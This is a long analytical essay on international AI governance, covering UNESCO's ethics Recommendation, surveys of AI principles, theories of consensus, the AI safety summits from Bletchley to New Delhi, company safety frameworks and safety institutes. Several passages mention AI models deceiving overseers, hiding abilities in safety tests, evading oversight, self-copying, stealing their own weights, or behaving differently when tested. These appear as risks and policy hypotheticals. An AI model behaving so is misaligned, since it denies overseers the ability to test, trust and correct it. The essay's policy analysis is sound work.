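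The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, has never formally approved UNESCO's agreement on AI ethics, the widest such agreement. It had no vote because it had left UNESCO in 2018, and it rejoined in 2023 but will leave again on 31 December 2026, according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*.

The text that UNESCO (2021) adopted sets out four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy, from gender equality to the protection of endangered languages. Much of it is general, but some passages are definite enough to break:

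- Governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.
- People, as a rule, should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI.
- A person or an existing legal body must always be responsible for what an AI system does.

The Recommendation is voluntary, and IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the countries that adopted it were known to use AI for the surveillance it rejects. The text does not define "mass surveillance", so a government can adopt it without openly contradicting itself by describing its own cameras and databases as ordinary policing.

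The main follow-up is a readiness assessment, in which a country reviews its own laws, schools, economy and technical capacity. By September 2026, 58 countries had completed one, and UNESCO was helping 78 write national policies, according to Arab News' *UNESCO’s Ethics of AI forum opens in Riyadh* (2026). This is practical help, especially for countries with few specialists. But the assessment measures what a country is able to do, so a country could do well on it while keeping its whole population under surveillance.

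Ministers and officials from 60 countries met in Riyadh that month and reaffirmed the Recommendation as a shared framework, in a joint statement from Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and a Saudi research centre. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reported that the head of the Saudi AI authority wanted countries to share principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures. Some adaptation is sensible, since a country with no AI industry needs different laws from one with several large developers. But the same freedom would also let a government interpret the ban on mass surveillance to suit its own priorities.

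### Counting agreement

By 2019 there were so many lists of AI principles that researchers began to count what they had in common. For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena searched the web for documents in five languages that set out ethical principles for AI, and found 84 from companies, governments and other bodies. They marked every passage about ethics and grouped similar terms under eleven headings, so that "explainability" and "disclosure", for instance, both counted as transparency.

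Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents, but none appeared in all of them. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, repeated the analysis with 200 documents and slightly different headings, and the same broad themes were again the most common.

| Principle | Share of 84 documents (2019) | Share of 200 documents (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | 87% | 83% |
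| **Justice and fairness** | 81% | 76% |
| **Avoiding harm; safety** | 71% | 78% |
| **Responsibility** | 71% | 67% |
| **Privacy** | 56% | 69% |

These percentages depend on how researchers choose and sort the documents. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, covered 36 prominent texts. All of them included some version of fairness, but only about two thirds mentioned human control of technology.

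The counts also include documents that were not written independently. The G20 copied the OECD's principles, and other authors surely borrowed too, so some of the agreement is repetition. A company's web page is given the same weight as a text from 42 governments, and companies wrote the largest share of the 84 documents.

The same words often had different meanings. Jobin and her colleagues found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Some treated responsibility as something only humans could have, while others suggested that an AI system might also be held to account. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the example of fairness. For some people it means that an AI system must not be biased when it sorts job applications, while for others it also covers who gets rich from AI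 and who loses work. A developer could therefore meet the first definition without addressing the wider concerns in the second.

Few of the documents had any means of making people comply. When the German group AlgorithmWatch reviewed more than 160 guidelines in 2020, it found enforcement mechanisms in only ten.

### Consensus, partial agreement or truce

People can agree on a principle even if their reasons for it differ, as Maritain saw with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Philosophers and lawyers have since explained in more detail how people who disagree about ethics can live under the same rules. Their accounts differ mainly on what would make those rules fail.

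The strongest form of agreement is an overlapping consensus, a term the American philosopher John Rawls introduced. In such a consensus, people who start from different beliefs accept the same principles and regard them as right.

Rawls looked for shared general principles, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less ambitious kind of agreement. In an incompletely theorised agreement, people settle a rule or a decision without settling the theory behind it. Sunstein noticed that people who cannot agree on a principle can often agree on a particular case. For example, three judges may all find for the same party, one because of an old precedent, one because of fairness and one because of the likely effects.

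In a truce, which Rawls called a modus vivendi, neither side thinks the rule is right. Each side keeps the rule because it would lose too much by breaking it while the other is strong. Rawls's example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants each believed that a ruler should enforce the true faith, so toleration would last only until one side could win.

Suppose several governments ban the release of any AI model that deceives its overseers, for example by hiding an ability during a safety test or lying about what it has done.

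With an overlapping consensus, officials in one country might support the ban because their religion condemns lying. Officials in another might think that deception keeps people from deciding for themselves, and those in a third that hidden faults get people killed. If one of these countries pulls far ahead in AI, its reason for supporting the ban still holds.

Under an incompletely theorised agreement, regulators might agree to block a model that had falsified a test log, then block a second for something similar, without ever settling why deception is wrong or who counts as an overseer. This approach works until a model hides a dissident's messages from state inspectors because its developer promised users privacy. A government that wanted deceptive models banned to keep AI under state control would call this deception, but one that wanted them banned to protect the public might not.

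In a truce, each government would willingly use a deceptive model if it were powerful enough, but fears that its rivals would do the same. The ban then lasts only as long as the governments can check on one another and none expects to win outright. Russia has offered this kind of arrangement, saying it will stay within the old New START limits as long as the United States does.

While a ban on deception by AI holds, outsiders can't easily tell why each government keeps it. One may believe in the ban, while another complies only as long as its rivals do. This ban should be easier than most, because a dictator has as much reason as a democrat to dislike being lied to by a machine. But removing deception takes time and money, and a government in a race might release a model it only half trusts, especially if it thinks the chance of losing control is small. A shared dislike of deception is not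 enough unless governments also believe that deception is dangerous.

Rawls was thinking mainly of citizens of one democracy, who share courts and a constitution. He hoped a truce could slowly become a consensus as people got used to the rules and saw their benefits. Rival countries share far fewer institutions, so that change might take longer or never happen.

### Applying these ideas to AI

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied Rawls's ideas to the debate about which values AI should have. He argues against trying to find the true morality and build it into machines. In his view, no existing theory is likely to be completely right, and even someone who found the right one could not persuade everybody else, so building it into a powerful technology would force it on people who reject it.

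He would look for principles that people can accept from their own points of view. National principles are a start, but some countries accept oppressive practices, decent societies also disagree about what is right, and AI crosses borders. He considers human rights the most promising worldwide candidate, because people have drawn on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions to defend them.

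Gabriel also considers two alternatives. People could ask which principles they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Rawls called this thought experiment the veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would probably choose safety and perhaps human control, and might insist that AI help the world's poorest people. Or people could vote on the principles, though economists have proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few reasonable-looking conditions at once.

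In 2020 he thought it was too early to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. Such a consensus would require principles that people from many cultures had helped to write, that gave definite guidance, and that people still supported after seeing them in practice. A year later, UNESCO's Recommendation made much progress on the first requirement but much less on the second. The meeting in Riyadh is some evidence of lasting support, though reaffirming a voluntary text commits a government to little.

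Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues were more hopeful in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). One of them, Yi Zeng, had helped write the Beijing principles. They argue that mistrust and misunderstanding between East Asia and the West are a bigger obstacle than real differences in values, and that countries can often agree on practical rules without agreeing on principles. They recommend translating more documents, rotating conferences between continents and doing more joint research. They add that some standards, such as those for safety, may have to be global, while others can vary between cultures.

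This argument is convincing about researchers, who often know each other's work only from the press, but less so about governments, because a state that monitors its citizens usually understands why others object.

Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea to a dispute among AI policy experts in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Some experts worried mostly about present harms such as biased software, and others about much more powerful systems in the future. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups work together wherever they wanted the same policy. Both might want researchers to be careful about publishing a dangerous technique, one group because criminals could use it now and the other because of what it might lead to. They recommended this approach only when a problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

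Experts who attend the same conferences can set aside a disagreement more easily than rival governments can. Still, Stix and Maas describe two weaknesses that matter at least as much between countries as among experts.

Such agreements can be brittle because the parties have not discussed their reasons. Nobody knows where the agreement stops, and a new kind of AI may reveal that the parties wanted different things. Stix and Maas reply that these agreements are stopgaps and that people should keep arguing about the deeper questions in the meantime. One practical answer, drawn from the ozone treaty, is to schedule expert reviews and make the rules easy to change. UNESCO tried to avoid the problem by not giving a single definition of AI, which could go out of date. This makes its Recommendation last longer but leaves its scope less clear.

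Agreements can also be too vague to matter. If people agree only that developers should "ensure responsible AI", they have neither settled their differences nor changed what anyone does. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds. They recommend agreeing on something concrete, such as a certificate that requires specific safety tests. This is the right remedy, but it makes agreement harder, because a list of tests shows a government which of its companies would fail, while it can endorse fairness without knowing the consequences.

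### Rights that no AI may violate

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) looked for values that are both widely shared and definite. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured, protect people from interference. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as schooling or health care. They would require every civilian AI system to respect negative rights, but would not require a system such as a cleaning robot to fulfil positive rights such as the right to a pension.

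They expect wide support for this, even among governments with poor human rights records. Those governments dislike human rights law because it limits what they can do, but no ruler wants machines killing people in the street without orders.

To make the rights definite, Bajgar and Horenovsky define a violation as whatever a chosen court would judge to be one. An AI system would learn to predict such judgments from laws, human feedback and past cases, of which the European Court of Human Rights alone has more than 60,000. Before acting, it would estimate how likely its plan was to violate a right and how serious the violation would be, and it would drop the plan if the risk was too high.

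The penalty for a violation has to outweigh anything the system could gain. Suppose that the most it can earn from its task is 100 points, and its designers will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation. The penalty should then be 100 divided by 0.001, or 100,000 points. A plan with a 1 in 500 chance of violating a right would carry an expected penalty of 200 points, twice the largest possible gain, so the system would reject it. (Bajgar and Horenovsky describe the number they divide by as the probability that the system respects the right, but the formula works only if it is the highest acceptable chance of a violation.)

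Letting a court decide what vague wording means would require governments to agree on the court. Rights such as free speech and privacy often conflict, and judges in Strasbourg, Beijing and Riyadh would weigh them differently. Bajgar and Horenovsky also leave out military and security uses, where governments disagree most.

Negative rights may also cover too little. Gabriel observes that they rule out certain acts but give no guidance on what AI should aim for, while positive rights give more guidance but have less support. A model that hides its abilities from a safety tester has not yet harmed anyone, so the rights to life and property would not clearly imply a ban on deceiving overseers. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention a possible new right not to be lied to by AI, which would help, but governments have not agreed on one.

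### Whose principles?

All these proposals face the objection that the American anthropologists raised in 1947. Jobin and her colleagues found that most guidelines came from richer countries, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. More than a third of the 84 documents came from the United States and Britain. This was partly because the researchers read documents in only five languages, all European. But most documents in the larger 2023 count also came from North America and western Europe.

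In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers in Western institutions, using Western data, often build their own values into systems used all over the world, without noticing that anyone might disagree. They think human rights would at least make those values explicit and open to argument.

Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that human rights have a particular history and that Western governments have sometimes used them as a political weapon, but reply that people elsewhere have adopted them for their own causes. Anti-colonial movements used the language of rights against Western rule, and indigenous peoples and protesters in the Arab Spring used it against their own governments. They also accept that rights do not cover everything that matters, such as goods people hold in common or the interests of animals.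 They see rights as a minimum that each society can add to.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that only Westerners want rights. It is weaker evidence that governments will accept rights as limits on AI, because Arab Spring protesters were claiming rights that their governments denied them. A text that satisfied those governments might leave out the protections the protesters wanted.

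## The first AI safety summits and the bodies they created, 2023-2024

Governments wrote most of their AI principles up to 2021 with single-purpose systems in mind. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write essays, legal letters and computer code, and four months later it released a much more capable model, GPT-4. The models learned these abilities from training on huge amounts of text, rather than being programmed with each one, and developers could not reliably predict what the next model would be able to do.

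In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of any model stronger than GPT-4 for six months, but the leading companies carried on. In May several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and so did Yi Zeng, who had helped write the Beijing principles. Politicians could not easily dismiss a warning from the people building the technology. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the three company heads that month and soon announced a summit on AI safety. He also wanted Britain to have a leading role in a field that American and Chinese companies dominated.

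### One text for Washington and Beijing

Delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. They endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which recognises that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation, and about models that do not do what people intend. The G20 principles of 2019, which the United States and China had both accepted, contained no similar warning.

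The governments did not agree on how much damage would count as catastrophic, or how likely it would have to be before anyone should act. They described frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the category changes as models improve. They wanted AI to follow "human intent" but did not specify whose. They set no limit on any model, and their only deadline was to meet again in 2024.

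This vagueness largely explains why the United States and China signed the same text, which did not require either government to change anything it was doing. Sunak had invited China over objections from members of his own party, arguing that a serious plan for AI had to involve all the leading AI powers. Both governments could find familiar language in the declaration. It contains passages on helping developing countries and working through existing international bodies, which Chinese diplomats regularly ask for, and others on "pro-innovation" regulation and the responsibility of developers, which suited the Americans. Countries could classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, and the text mentions human rights but not democracy.

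On the second day, the hosts convened a smaller group for more practical talks. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China, which had helped to describe the danger, was not in this group and had no part in the arrangement for testing the models.

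The Bletchley summit mainly gave governments a deadline and a reason to meet again. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes that week, and the participants commissioned a scientific report on the risks of AI. Britain already had a government team working on frontier AI, so it might have founded its institute anyway, but probably no one would have produced an international report without the summit.

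### Seoul, without China's signature

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024. It produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies.

| Text | Who agreed to it | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration, November 2023** | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Signed |
| **Seoul Declaration, May 2024** | 10 countries and the EU | Did not sign |
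| **Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024** | 27 countries and the EU | Attended but did not join |
| **Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024** | 16 companies, later 20 | Zhipu signed, and later MiniMax and 01.AI |

The ministers described the risks in more detail than the Bletchley delegates had. In their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they named two abilities that could create severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to a terrorist group or other non-state actor making chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next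 summit, in Paris in February 2025, but governments had not agreed on any by then.

Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not join the ministers' agreement in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand did. Ireland's absence matters little because the European Union took part, but China's matters a great deal. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that Chinese officials came to Seoul and discussed safety, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that China was not part of the agreement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, points out that China signed again in Paris, so it had not rejected the summits altogether.

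The ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration were the same ones that had met the companies on the second day at Bletchley. They promised to protect "democratic values", a phrase China had accepted in the G20 principles, so the wording alone probably does not explain China's absence. The new group was more like a club of American allies and partners, who planned to share information about models with one another.

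### What the companies promised

The companies made more definite promises than the governments did. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI laws and policies, required each company to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it the company would:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it was reduced;
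- test its models against those thresholds before release and, where appropriate, during training;
- explain which safeguards it would apply as a model came close to a threshold;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model might cross it, Anthropic must add filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and protect the model's weights better against theft. It turned on these safeguards in May 2025.

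Each company chose its own thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, quotes policies that measure danger in different ways. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. If a rival had already released a model that gives novices dangerous help, a new model that gives the same help would cross OpenAI's threshold, because the comparison with 2021 stays fixed, but it might not cross Meta's, because it would no longer be unique. In the UK government's announcement of the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yi Zeng had already asked for thresholds that work together across companies and countries.

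### What they delivered

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR found that 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks. The eight without one included IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

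Some of the frameworks also lack things that the companies had promised to put in them.

| Element | How many of the 12 frameworks include it |
|---|---|
| **Safeguards on release** | 12 |
| **Protection of model weights** | 11 |
| **Capability thresholds** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting release** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 8 |
| **Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities** | 7 |

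*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", so it would be very hard for an outsider to prove that they had broken a promise.

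These scores need careful interpretation because aviation has had decades to develop its rules, and a low score shows that a company has promised little on paper, which doesn't mean it behaves recklessly. But a company that copied the best existing practice among the companies on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most could therefore have promised much more by adopting practices that already existed.

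The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and such grades depend on judgment. The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. This finding depends less on judgment, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

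### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and other companies modelled theirs on it. Anthropic presented the policy as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that no longer implies the company would pause.

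Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A report from RAND, an American research institute, had found that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

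The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards, but it now only recommends that the industry protect model weights from theft by foreign governments. It also promised to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has the same basic structure.

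Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. A clause had always let the company relax its safeguards if a reckless competitor was about to cause a disaster, and the policy's second version widened this to any competitor about to reach a threshold without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it might mean stopping. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a dangerous model and that others will copy the retreat without adopting the new reports. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

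They are right that a promise nobody expects a company to keep is worth little, but the change also affects what other companies can expect. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from looser ones and will tighten them if rivals do so first or if it has a clear lead. In an assurance game, a player who waits for others to move first makes the bad outcome more likely, especially if the others are waiting too.

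The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the threshold. The companies had allowed themselves to change their approach as long as they explained why in public. Anthropic did explain, so it followed the rule about openness but gave up most of the substance of the commitments.

The commitments still had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the other nine companies published theirs afterwards, and several would probably not have done so without a public deadline. Lawmakers then built on the idea. California and New York now require large developers to publish frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to supply them to regulators. California can fine a company up to $1 million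 for each violation of its framework, but the company writes the framework itself and can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

### The safety institutes

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In Seoul the ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network, which began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network and its two most important institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

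| | Original name | Name in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| **United States** | AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| **Network** | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

The network changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a way to keep up with the technology, and testing largely as a way to build the trust that businesses and the public need before they adopt AI. All ten members can support that aim more easily than they could support limits on dangerous models.

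Members have tested models together since 2024. In one exercise they checked whether safeguards held in ten languages, from Kiswahili to Telugu, which no single institute could easily have done. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their first joint guidance, completed that year. The guidance covers how to choose a test, how to bring out a model's full abilities and how to record results so that others can compare them. Shared methods are useful because two laboratories can get very different scores from the same model if they give it different instructions or more time. Companies and governments still have to decide what score is too dangerous.

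The British institute has had a clearer effect on what companies do than the network has. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its models Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that the institute found. The companies might have missed at least some of these without outside testers.

The American institute had also completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards so that it could see what the models themselves could do, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Its political position is much weaker. In April the White House removed its new director after four days. In June officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times'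 *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November it still had no permanent leader, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although most of the leading companies are American.

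Some people see an advantage in the move towards the White House because it might bring the institute more money and attention. The move could also make the institute less useful to other countries, since an institute that reports in secret to its own government does nothing to reassure rivals, even if it improves its own country's security.

### A scientific report for everyone

The governments at Bletchley also asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on what researchers know about the risks of general-purpose AI. An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each with contributions from about 100 experts. Governments, including China's, and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. By contrast, governments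 approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. Bengio's team doesn't need such approval, so it can work faster and write more bluntly, but no government has committed itself to the findings.

The experts agree that models have improved quickly, that they can help with cyberattacks and some steps in making biological weapons, and that existing safeguards do not work reliably. In the 2025 edition they disagreed deeply about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still records wide disagreement about how likely it is. It also reports that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which affects every safety institute because a model may behave well in a test and differently afterwards.

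The report does not recommend policies, which helps explain why governments with opposing policies can support it. It is hard to name a law that resulted from it. The report has made it harder for officials to dismiss the risks as science fiction, and it gives small countries an assessment they could not afford to produce themselves. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

### The Hiroshima code and the European convention

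Two other agreements from this period began outside the AI safety summits. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named after the Hiroshima summit where G7 leaders had started the process that produced it. The code's eleven actions include testing models before release, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. Much of the code overlaps with what companies promised at the Seoul summit, where leaders also endorsed it.

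Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the Hiroshima code by answering a standard questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the responses. About twenty took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu that had made no promise in Seoul. The scheme probably made the Japanese companies somewhat more open, but what it collected from the American developers was mostly information they published elsewhere. Nobody checks whether the answers are true, and companies face no penalty for staying out.

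The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, wrote the first AI treaty that countries from any region can join. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use, and that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The treaty gives legal force to ideas from earlier, voluntary OECD and UNESCO texts.

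The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It generally excludes research and development on systems not yet in use. Governments must apply it to their own agencies, but they can either apply the same duties to private companies or address the risks from those companies in some other way. The American government had pushed for this flexibility. Under these terms, a member could meet many of its duties while barely regulating the training of frontier models.

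By the spring of 2025 the United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Japan had all signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, before it comes into force. A country that has signed but not ratified must not undermine the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties. The European Union already had a stricter AI law, so the convention is more likely to change conduct in countries without one.

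### Companies hold the models

All these bodies depend on information that private companies own. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let the British institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access has since improved but remains voluntary, so a company that dislikes the institute's findings could stop giving it access. The Associated Press notes that companies can also limit what independent testing firms see, or stop using them.

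The AI safety institutes are more like the experts whom the IAEA began sending to review reactors after Three Mile Island, who came only when a government invited them, than like the agency's nuclear inspectors, who have a treaty right to enter plants. The institutes also have less to measure than inspectors who can weigh plutonium. A tester who finds no dangerous ability in an AI model may have asked the wrong questions, and the people who know best what to ask usually work for the developer.

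Testing before public release may also come too late. Companies first use new models internally, where a model could already help write the code for its successor or steal its own weights. Anthropic's new risk reports cover some of these internal models, and Williams and Freund consider this coverage a real improvement. But Anthropic decides which internal models are risky enough to include and what to remove before publication, and it has to bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances.

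A home government can overcome much of this. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the American institute, part of the same department, was only marginally involved in either decision. The Bletchley and Seoul commitments did not require the United States to act, or to consult other countries before it did. Those countries have no comparable power over an American company's model before its release.

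## Wider summits and the United Nations process, 2025-2026

Most countries took no part in the agreements at Bletchley and Seoul. In 2025 and 2026 the summits grew until close to half of the UN's members endorsed their declarations, and the UN set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue open to all its members. Governments promised less about dangerous AI as more of them joined.

### Paris drops the warning

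France and India chaired the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They called it the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety". President Emmanuel Macron wanted Europe to build more AI of its own, and he announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI projects as the summit began.

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union initially signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), according to Business Standard (2025). Like earlier summit texts, it covers only civilian AI. Most of it concerns access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and the market power of a few companies. Safety is one of seven qualities listed in its priority of making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push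 for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments from Seoul. The only specific risk they promised to keep working on was the one to the integrity of information. They did not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm, or the Seoul ministers' concern about models that help make weapons or that evade human oversight.

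China signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told attendees that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

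### New Delhi brings everyone back

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Tens of thousands of people attended, and the Indian government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported that the United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration. The three had not all supported the same summit text since Bletchley.

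| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First endorsers** | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 86 countries and two organisations |
| **United States, Britain and China** | All three | China only | All three |
| **Danger from advanced AI** | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | Risks to the integrity of information | "Potential security aspects", which governments should understand better |
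| **Response** | Shared research, testing and national policies based on risk | More work on transparency, and support for a UN panel and dialogue | Voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation" |

The Indian organisers had named one of the summit's seven themes "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration called it "Secure and Trusted AI". Under that heading, governments acknowledged a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. This could be useful to a country that has no safety institute, but nobody has to contribute to it or use it. Nearly all the other themes also come with a voluntary charter, platform or set of principles.

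In New Delhi, companies also promised to publish summary data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. The testing may well benefit speakers of languages such as Hindi and Swahili, since safeguards often work worse outside English. Neither promise would require a company to withhold a model, whereas in Seoul companies had promised not to release one whose risks they could not control.

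Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today. On the same day the United States signed a separate declaration with India that favoured entrepreneurship and innovation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, thought the American signature on the main declaration showed how little was in it. She called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" and said the AI industry had approved its agenda.

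Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said the most important thing was that they existed at all. He wanted countries to build on them with binding law.

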